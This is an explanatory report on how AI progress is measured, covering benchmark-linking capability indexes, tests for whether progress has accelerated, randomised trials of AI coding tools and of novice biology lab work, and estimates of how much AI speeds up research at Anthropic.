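Another way to compare models across years is to link many benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

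score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores at once.

Models that took more than one test link the tests together. Suppose model A took only an old test, model Z took only a new one, and model M took both. On the old test, M scored 88% and A scored 50%. On the new test, Z scored 50% and M scored 12%. If both slopes are 1, each gap corresponds to 2 units of ability, so Z is 4 units above A even though they never answered the same question.

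The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving the slopes. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. GPT-5's score is about 15% higher, but that doesn't mean the model is 15% more capable, just as 15 °C is not 50% hotter than 10 °C. Differences between scores can be compared, so another 20-point gain would be an improvement of the same size on this scale.

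A single number predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, but it hides differences between developers. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Any leaked questions or wrong answer keys in the component benchmarks also affect the index. The index agrees well with METR's time horizons. When Ho and colleagues used it to predict the horizons of models they had held back, it explained 85% of the variation on a logarithmic scale.

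### Epoch AI's tests for acceleration

Ho and colleagues also searched the index for a date when progress sped up. Their best candidate was April 2024, when the frontier's rate of improvement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on the paper's original scale. The ratio of 1.95 was just short of the 2 they required to declare an acceleration. When they tried the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average, so the April 2024 result was weak evidence that progress had sped up.

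In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a more thorough test, described in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It used four measures of progress: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and a measure based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

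A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so Epoch judged the curves on their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured how far the forecasts were from the next six months of results, then added one more observation and repeated this. It also tried four ways of preparing the data, partly because frequent releases can look like faster progress.

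Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but WeirdML did not. Across those three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted scores nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine an exact growth rate.

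The three positive results are not fully independent, because the capabilities index includes some of the same mathematics benchmarks as the mathematics index. All three also lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models by trial and error. WeirdML gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have trained for less. Its result may mean that the acceleration was limited to certain kinds of task. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so they could easily have missed a change.

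### Start dates, models and scales

Starting the METR trend in 2019 gives a doubling time of about seven months, or growth of 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's early 2026 update, puts current growth at about 10 times a year, compared with about 3 times before 2024. Both rates can be correct for their periods, but a forecast based on the recent one assumes that whatever caused the acceleration will continue.

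Past data cannot settle how the trend will continue. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four models of growth fit METR's newer data equally well but give very different forecasts. A reply points out that data back to 2019 would probably rule out some of these models, leaving a straight line or a slightly faster curve on the logarithmic scale.

The choice of models matters most over short periods. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Mythos Preview in April 2026. Time horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 16 hours for Mythos Preview give a doubling time of 2.8 months. The ends of the interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 and 55 hours, give 4.2 and 1.7 months. Even this range may be based on the wrong version of Mythos Preview, because METR tested an early one that, according to Barry, seems notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched.

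Progress can appear to be speeding up on one scale but not on another. In the following example, a model's time horizon doubles every year. The last column uses METR's formula with β set to 1.

| Year | Time horizon (hours) | Doublings since year 1 | Success on two-hour tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 33 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 67 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 80 |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 89 |

Progress accelerates when measured in hours, with yearly gains of 1, 2, 4 and 8, but is constant when measured in doublings. On a benchmark of two-hour tasks, the yearly gain falls from 17 points to 9, and a journalist might report that AI progress is stalling.

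Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure solves this problem. Nobody has a scale on which one unit is always the same amount of capability, the way one degree on a thermometer is always the same amount of warming. Lewis writes that benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. If Lewis is right, "AI capability doubled" has no definite meaning, although "the time horizon doubled" does.

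Some evidence of acceleration would remain even if the scale were changed. Smoothly stretching a scale can turn a straight line into a curve, but it cannot create a sudden jump or a sharp change of slope at one date. Epoch's finding that scores jumped when reasoning models arrived is therefore less sensitive to the choice of scale than a claim that progress has been gradually accelerating.

### If policy depended on these measures

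The computing used to train a model is easier to define than its capability, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) gives reasons to doubt that regulators could avoid these problems by counting computing instead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes there that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a rule that applied only above that level would have missed them. Anthropic has a stake in how governments regulate its models, but Ho and colleagues found a similar trend. They estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though their estimates range from no fall to fiftyfold. At the central rate, the models that could be trained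 under a fixed threshold would become much more capable every year.

A regulator who wanted to limit the pace of progress would therefore have to measure capability itself. A rule against doubling the time horizon in less than three months would need a start date and a way of choosing models, both agreed in advance, and many tasks that the best models still fail. METR's interval for Mythos Preview would not have shown whether Anthropic had broken such a rule. Ho and colleagues' detector usually caught a simulated doubling of the pace within two or three months, but its rate of false alarms makes it better suited to starting an investigation than to imposing a penalty.

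A binding limit would also give developers a reason to want low scores, whereas they now gain from high ones and put effort into elicitation. The regulator would therefore need its own testers, with enough access and computing power to get a model's best performance without the developer's help.

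## Controlled experiments on work done with AI

Benchmarks, time horizons and capability indexes measure what a model can do on tasks that someone else has prepared. An employer usually wants to know how much sooner its staff would finish their own work with AI. A randomised trial measures this more directly, by randomly assigning which people may use AI, or which tasks they may use it on, and then comparing the results.

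### What a trial estimates

If a company simply compared programmers who use AI with programmers who don't, the users might be faster because they are keener or have easier work. When a coin flip decides, such differences even out on average, and only chance differences remain. METR, which has run two of the best-known trials, expresses the effect as a change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed)/(average time with AI not allowed) − 1

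If tasks take 45 minutes with AI allowed and 60 minutes without it, S is −25%, with the negative sign meaning less time. The same time saving is a larger percentage when expressed as a change in output, since someone who needs 50% less time gets 100% more done per hour.

S measures the effect of permission to use AI. Some people with permission will not use it, and some without permission will use it anyway. Both make the two groups more alike, which usually moves S towards zero.

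The result also depends on what the researchers measure. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or something related to it, with a typical paper using about five. Even to measure how long a task took, some researchers used a clock and others a questionnaire. If a developer disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool", the answer does not show whether they noticed no change or lost time. Positive results were more common when researchers asked for people's impressions than when they took objective measurements or ran statistical tests.

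Counts of output, such as lines of code or the number of changes, can rise without more work getting done. AI can write longer code that does the same job, and developers can split one change into two.

The effect of AI also depends on who uses it and on the task. In the studies that Wittig and colleagues reviewed, junior developers tended to gain more, results for senior developers conflicted, and gains shrank as tasks became more complex. Few researchers examined such influences, and the median paper on productivity discussed only one.

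### The Copilot trials

In an early trial of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot took 55.8% less time than those without it. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) describes this as a 55.8% productivity increase, which understates the gain, because finishing in 44.2% of the time more than doubles output per hour.

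That was a favourable task for the tool. It was small and self-contained, the developers could see the automated tests their code had to pass, and the model's training data probably included many similar programs.

Cui and colleagues then ran field trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks. If the tasks stayed the same size, that corresponds to about 21% less time per task, well under half the saving in the web server trial. The gain also varied by company, with weekly pull requests rising 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that the 26% came mainly from junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

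Unlike the web server trial, the field trials used real work, but they measured it by counting finished pieces, a number developers can raise by splitting the work into smaller pieces. Neither study used a model as strong as GPT-4, so both are now mainly of historical interest.

### METR's early-2025 trial

METR designed its first trial to use real work and to measure an outcome that developers could not inflate by splitting tasks. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and saved about 1,500 changes to it, and the project had about 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

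Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers had defined the tasks before the flip, they could not choose smaller ones for AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and METR gave them basic training in Cursor.

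The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, which took two hours on average. They recorded their own working time, including any repairs after another developer had reviewed the code. To allow for some tasks being harder than others, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log(time) = α + β × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

and converted β into a percentage with S = e^β − 1. The result was +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. The developers took longer when they could use AI.

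This result contradicted the forecasts. Before seeing any results, 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists forecast large time savings. The developers forecast a smaller saving, and at the end of the study they still thought they had saved time.

| | Change in time | Time for a task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning specialists' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
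| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The evidence is stronger that the developers misjudged AI's effect than that AI slowed them down. On the equation's logarithmic scale, the measured result is about 2.2 standard errors from zero effect and about five from the developers' estimate of −20%. Even if AI had made no difference, their estimate would have been wrong by 20 percentage points.

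The developers' forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. But they misjudged the difference AI made, perhaps because a developer does each task only once and never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

The 19% is the effect of being allowed to use AI. In the screen recordings that METR labelled, developers used no AI on 16.4% of the tasks where it was allowed, and used it on three of the 54 where it was not. The share of tasks done with AI therefore differed by about 78 percentage points between the two conditions. If permission had no effect when it didn't change whether developers used AI, the effect of using AI was closer to +25%.

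### Why the developers took longer

Developers who are free to ignore a tool should lose little time to it unless they misjudge when it helps. Becker and colleagues therefore count over-optimism as one of five likely causes of the slowdown. The other four concern how well AI could do this kind of work: the projects were large and complex, the developers knew them very well, much of what they knew was not written down, and the AI's suggestions were often unusable.

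The screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one developer wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting everything and doing it by hand. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of tasks developers had often done before. Some found AI very helpful on unfamiliar tasks, including one who said it had saved him three hours on a feature he had never used.

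Critics might suspect that the developers did not know how to use the tools. Nearly all had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor before, and METR saw no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with it. One developer with more than 50 hours did seem to save time, about 25%. After the paper appeared, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. Adding his tasks moved the estimated time saving for experienced users to about zero. Because one developer's data can erase the effect, these results don't show whether more practice would have helped.

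Some developers may have accepted slower work because it was easier. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, and several said AI made the work less tiring, though others noticed no difference. The trial measured time, so its results would not show this benefit.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes in all. Besides the five likely ones, they found unclear evidence on ten and evidence against six. The rejected ones include some obvious suspicions about the experiment itself:

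- Developers who used a similar editor in both conditions still took 24% longer with AI, so an unfamiliar editor does not explain the result.
- Timing the screen recordings gave a slowdown of 25%, against 24% from the developers' own records of the same tasks.
- Some changes had not been through review by the end of the study. Even extreme assumptions about the missing repair time gave slowdowns of 14% to 23%.

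The trial was too small to separate the likely causes, and Becker and colleagues warn readers not to rely on any single one.

### The statistical criticism

Ben Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objects to calling the study a randomised controlled trial, because all 16 developers worked under both conditions and there was no separate control group. METR randomised the tasks instead, and the developers chose the order they did them in. Recht argues that one task can therefore affect the next, for instance through practice or fatigue. The equation assumes that the errors for different tasks are unrelated, so he considers the error bars made up.

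Having every developer work both with and without AI is a sensible choice for so small a trial. Some developers are much faster than others, and if the trial had split them into two groups of eight, those differences could easily have hidden the effect of AI. Letting developers choose the order of their tasks is a more serious problem, because if they tended to save the tasks with AI for the end of the day, tiredness would look like an effect of AI. None of them reported doing this, but METR did not track their whole working day and could not rule it out.

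Recht would accept only a simple summary, the average times in the two conditions with their standard deviations. That comparison makes AI look worse, with a 34% difference between the raw averages. The equation reduced this to 19% because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. Recht also asked METR to release its data, which it has done. CMU Statistics' *Effect of AI on programming productivity* now uses the data for an exercise and suggests a model in which the effect of AI can differ between developers.

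His doubts about the error bars matter more when people apply the result to other developers. The interval starts at +2%, so it has little room to widen before it includes zero. It did widen somewhat when METR resampled whole developers as well as tasks, to account for chance in which 16 people took part. The trial is good evidence that these developers did not get the large time saving they believed they had, but only moderate evidence that AI made similar developers slower.

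The slowdown is not evidence about programmers in general. Becker and colleagues say that small new projects, or work on unfamiliar code, could well have gone much faster with AI. METR (2025) also worried that readers would take the slowdown to mean that AI tools were not useful. Its own tests had just shown models completing tasks that take people one to two hours. Despite his objections, Recht calls the tools incredibly useful and agrees that people greatly overestimate how much time the tools save them.

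### The follow-up

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. Some of the projects were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Interval |
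|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR's page reports the second and third figures as a "speedup" of −18% and −4%. The minus signs mean that tasks took less time, not that the developers became slower.

People have misread the result in both directions. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, says that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", perhaps because it mistakes −18% for another slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, found posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost, which METR did not claim. The −18% comes from ten people, its interval includes zero, and METR considers the data unreliable.

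The change between the trials is clearer than either result in the second one. For the returning developers, the ratio of time with AI to time without it was about 31% lower than the ratio in the first trial. If the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval for that drop would run from about 5% to 50%, which excludes zero. But the first estimate covers all 16 original developers, while the second covers only the ten who agreed to come back, and they may have done better with AI from the start.

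The 19% slowdown comes from developers using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, mostly in February and March 2025, and does not describe today's tools. METR's time-horizon estimates for the best models have since risen from one or two hours to at least 16 hours, and METR thinks developers probably saved more time in early 2026 than in the first trial. Anyone who still cites the slowdown as a fact about AI coding tools is underclaiming in the way Bowman described. The follow-up does not give a reliable new figure, though, because it missed much of the work where AI helps most.

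### The work that stayed out of the trial

Developers who joined METR's follow-up study had to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI. By late 2025 an increasing number refused to join, even though METR was paying them to work on projects of their own choice. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were not submitting some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from joining.

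This is a selection effect, and a simple example shows how large it can be. Suppose all of a developer's tasks take equally long without AI. He submits 70% of them, on which AI saves 5% of the time, and withholds the other 30%, on which it saves 60%. The trial measures a saving of 5%. His true saving is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60% = 21.5%

The coin flip cannot correct this, because it makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that developers submit. If the withheld tasks were also twice as long as the others, the true saving would be about 30%.

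METR concludes that its results are probably a lower bound on the time AI saves. This depends on the developers correctly judging which tasks AI speeds up most, and the first trial showed that they can badly misjudge AI's effect. If AI saved only 10% on the withheld tasks in the example, the true saving would be 6.5%, close to the measured one. Still, a drop from 20 hours to two is easier to notice than a change of a few minutes, so the developers were probably right about at least some of the tasks they withheld.

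Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the tasks they did finish without AI were unusually quick, which would make AI look worse. Agents also made time harder to record. A developer who supervises three agents on separate tasks for an hour has spent about 20 minutes on each task, but might record an hour for each. Some developers added more tests or documentation when they had AI, and a comparison of times doesn't measure that improvement in the work.

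The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. METR heard no complaints about it during recruitment, but one developer said afterwards that he would be unlikely to take part again if he had to give up AI on half his work.

### New designs

METR has proposed six ways to study the question from now on. Each solves part of the problem.

| Design | Advantage | Remaining difficulty |
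|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trials, perhaps better paid | Fewer people and tasks would stay out | Long projects do not fit |
| Fixed tasks that METR sets | Developers cannot withhold any | The tasks may not resemble their usual work |
| Randomising developers instead of tasks | Nobody can withhold only the tasks that suit AI | More developers may refuse, and the result is less precise |
| Records of ordinary AI use | They cover work that trials miss | Nobody sees the same work done without AI |
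| Questionnaires | They are cheap and cover all kinds of work | People misjudge how much time they save |
| Tests of agents working alone | They need no volunteers | They do not show how people work with agents |

Randomising developers could make the estimate much less precise. The 57 developers in the follow-up did about 14 tasks each. If the times of one developer's tasks had a correlation of 0.3, Miller's formula for related questions gives a margin of error about 2.2 times as wide as for the same number of unrelated tasks. METR would need far more developers to make up for this, and it is already struggling to recruit them.

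Fixed tasks would have the same weakness as the Copilot web server trial, although METR could choose longer and more realistic ones. METR could also give the same tasks to new developers every year and measure how the time saved changes. This is harder when developers bring their own work, because the kind of work they bring keeps changing.

METR has already tried using records, in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). A language model read 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of METR's technical staff and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. METR compared these estimates with the time the staff had spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times.

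These numbers probably err in the opposite direction from the trial, which missed tasks that developers wanted to give to AI. The transcripts include only tasks that people did give to AI, and some of those were probably jobs nobody would have bothered with otherwise. Doing a five-hour job in ten minutes with AI does not save five hours if the person would otherwise have skipped it. Nobody has timed people on these tasks either, so the result depends on the language model's guess at how long they take. Questionnaires also rely on guesses, and in METR's 2026 survey the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI.

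### Novices in a biology laboratory

A trial outside programming combined two of these designs, fixed tasks and randomisation by person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that resembles the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Safety researchers worry about this because models were already outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving.

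The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance, and staff judged their samples without knowing which group each came from.

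Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The trial did not show the clear advantage for the AI group that one might have expected from the written tests, but nine successes were too few to show that AI made no difference. The interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

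Results on the individual steps were more favourable to AI. Growing cells was the only core task that many people completed, and 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at it, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is weaker evidence, because people chose whether to keep attending and those who stayed may have differed between the groups. The share of people who reached a step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

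Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after finding that the main result was uninformative, so the estimate is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial. A modest benefit fits the data best, but the data do not rule out a large benefit or no benefit.

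Part of the gap between the written tests and the laboratory probably exists because written questions cannot test practical skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination or recognising by eye that they are unhealthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The written tests also contain questions that experts wrote in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI ordered materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones.

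The participants' opinions of AI changed over the eight weeks in a way that METR's developers' did not. People with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. A beginner whose sample fails learns fairly quickly that the advice was no good, but a developer who finishes a task in 71 minutes has working code and no sign that he could have finished in 60 without AI.

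The trial provides little evidence about what a determined person could do with current AI. OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks before the trial ended, so nearly all the work relied on older models. The AI group's only training in using AI was a four-hour course, and four in ten of its members never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models make fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences and people are getting better at using them.

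## Self-reports and estimates of faster AI research

AI companies use their current models to develop the next ones, so the time AI saves their staff affects how fast AI improves. A randomised trial would be the best way to measure that saving, but programmers increasingly refuse to take part in experiments that require them to work without AI. Companies instead ask staff how much faster they have become, measure how much code they write, or track the scores of successive models. In 2026 these methods produced figures for Anthropic ranging from less than 2 to 12. The figures conflict less than they seem to, because the methods measure different things.

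### Speed, value, output and pace

Suppose a researcher has to analyse an experiment's results. The analysis would take her four hours and 200 lines of code by hand, but it takes one hour with AI. She then spends another hour having the AI build an 1,800-line interactive dashboard, which would have taken 16 hours by hand. She would never have built the dashboard without AI, and it is worth about as much to the project as half an hour of her ordinary work.

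| What she might report | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the task she had to do | 4 hours by hand, 1 with AI | 4x |
| Speed on everything she did | 20 hours by hand, 2 with AI | 10x |
| Lines of code per hour | 1,000 with AI, 50 without | 20x |
| Value of her work per hour | 4.5 hours' worth in 2 hours | 2.25x |

None of these is the same as the pace of her laboratory's research, which may not have changed at all if everyone is waiting for a training run to finish.

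METR, which gives the dashboard example, thinks many people give the 10x kind of figure when asked about AI. They compare the time their current tasks take with the time the same tasks would take by hand, including tasks they would have skipped without AI. Even if the question were clearer, they would have to imagine a month of work that never happened. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who had just finished the tasks still misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

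### The bottleneck formula

If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, a job that used to take one hour takes (1 − s) + s/k hours. The overall gain is

1/((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast, the whole job goes 1/(0.5 + 0.042), or about 1.85, times as fast. An infinitely fast AI would only raise this to 2, because the other half would take as long as before. For the whole job to go 12 times as fast, even an infinitely fast AI would have to speed up at least 92% of it.

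The share s has to describe how people spent their time before AI. Suppose a company's staff now spend half their time on work that AI makes 12 times as fast. An hour of their current work would have taken 0.5 + 0.5 × 12 = 6.5 hours by hand, so the gain on that mix of work is 6.5. If the work that AI speeds up had instead taken half their time before AI, the gain on their earlier mix of work would be 1.85.

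The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. In practice, they do more of the tasks that have become faster, and the extra work may or may not be valuable.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers how much AI changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer for speed was 3x. METR asked about value in three ways, including how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and the median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

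On one of the value questions, the median respondent also estimated a gain of 1.3x for March 2025 and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. The 1.3x estimate is consistent with what people said at the time, but this is weak support because the developers in METR's trial misjudged AI's effect in the same period.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They may have corrected for the tendency to overestimate gains that METR's trial had found, or overcorrected for it. They may also do work that AI helps with less. METR leans weakly towards thinking that their answers are closer to the truth than those of other groups.

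Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions, and METR looked at each case in detail. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described achievements that did not fit what METR knew of the agents' abilities. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than value. The last two gave too little information to judge.

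The sample is also unrepresentative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, but METR's staff and their contacts responded at a much higher rate. METR still considers average gains of the reported size plausible and recommends that AI companies run similar surveys. It suggests asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work.

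### Anthropic's 4x figure

An early poll of Anthropic's heaviest AI users on staff, quoted on LessWrong by wunan, gave a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x, so a few very high answers probably raised the average. Anthropic's staff surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the survey results cited there were little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarse answer options, and more generally thought the report had not adequately supported its conclusion.

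In April 2026 Anthropic published the system card (a technical description) of Claude Mythos Preview. It reported a 4x productivity gain, based on an internal Slack poll of about 130 people, but said that AI was still well short of doubling the pace of Anthropic's progress.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what 4x meant. His *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* lists several possible meanings. The figure might mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, or that AI is as useful as a fourfold increase in staff. The most demanding meaning is that AI is as useful as having every employee think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast, which Greenblatt calls serial labour acceleration. He guessed that this acceleration was about 1.55x, and thought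 that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

Greenblatt used a simple model to work out what a true 4x would do to AI progress. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster employees do not supply, so he assumes

research pace = labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

With four times the labour and the same computing power, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. He assumes that research drives two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs drive the rest, so overall progress is 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75, times as fast. His exponents are guesses. He also considers 0.3 and 0.7 plausible for labour, which would make overall progress about 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast.

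Anthropic wrote that doubling its overall progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the 4x it observed, or about 40x. On Greenblatt's central assumptions, 5.3x would be enough. Either Anthropic had a much more conservative model of research, or its 4x did not measure the input to Greenblatt's formula. He suspected that the poll mostly captured "vibes", and asked the company to publish the question and say how seriously it took the answers.

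### Eight times as much code

Anthropic later reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared projects as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in a note that this probably means each researcher gets more than twice as much done, even if AI helps only with code, though not all of his colleagues agree.

Kwa starts from a standard economic formula for output that needs two ingredients, here code and everything else a researcher does. If code output rises by a factor M and the rest stays the same, the researcher's total output rises by

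U = M^β

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.83.

Kwa chose β = 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. His conclusion depends heavily on this choice. If researchers spend a third of their time on code, the same formula gives exactly 2, and at 30% it gives about 1.87.

Kwa's estimate of U depends much less on how easily code can replace other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less of their time coding, so AI must have made coding at least 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and a fourfold speed-up is enough. The estimate is 2.75 in one case and 3.07 in the other.

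Under the bottleneck formula, by contrast, code output could not rise eightfold if coding was half the work. Even if coding took no time, people could do at most twice as much of their other work, so they would have no use for more than twice the code. So either extra code can partly replace other work, for example by letting researchers test ideas instead of debating them, or much of the extra code is worth little.

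Kwa considers the possibility that AI writes more lines to do the same job. This happened in METR's 2025 trial, where developers added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's figure by the middle of that range leaves 4.4 times as much code. In a version of Kwa's model where AI speeds up routine code more than important code, this adjustment lowers the researcher's gain from 2.33–2.66 to 1.84–2.08.

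He doubts that wordy code explains much more than a factor of two of the increase. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, and AI was already writing most of the code by late 2025.

It is harder to adjust estimates for working code that nobody needed. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. A commenter on Kwa's note described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. If research at Anthropic works like that, the extra code could reflect much more activity with little increase in discoveries.

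Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5x per researcher. This can be consistent with Anthropic's statement that its overall progress had not doubled, because Greenblatt's formula, using Kwa's figure of 2.83 and unchanged computing, makes research only 1.77 times as fast.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff studied the pace of progress inside Anthropic by examining internal records and holding about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

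Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, records of code and AI spending, staff surveys, and internal forecasts. It denied a few requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as its main public measurement. AECI scores rose an estimated 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

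The interval understates the total uncertainty. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it covers only uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models to analyze. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

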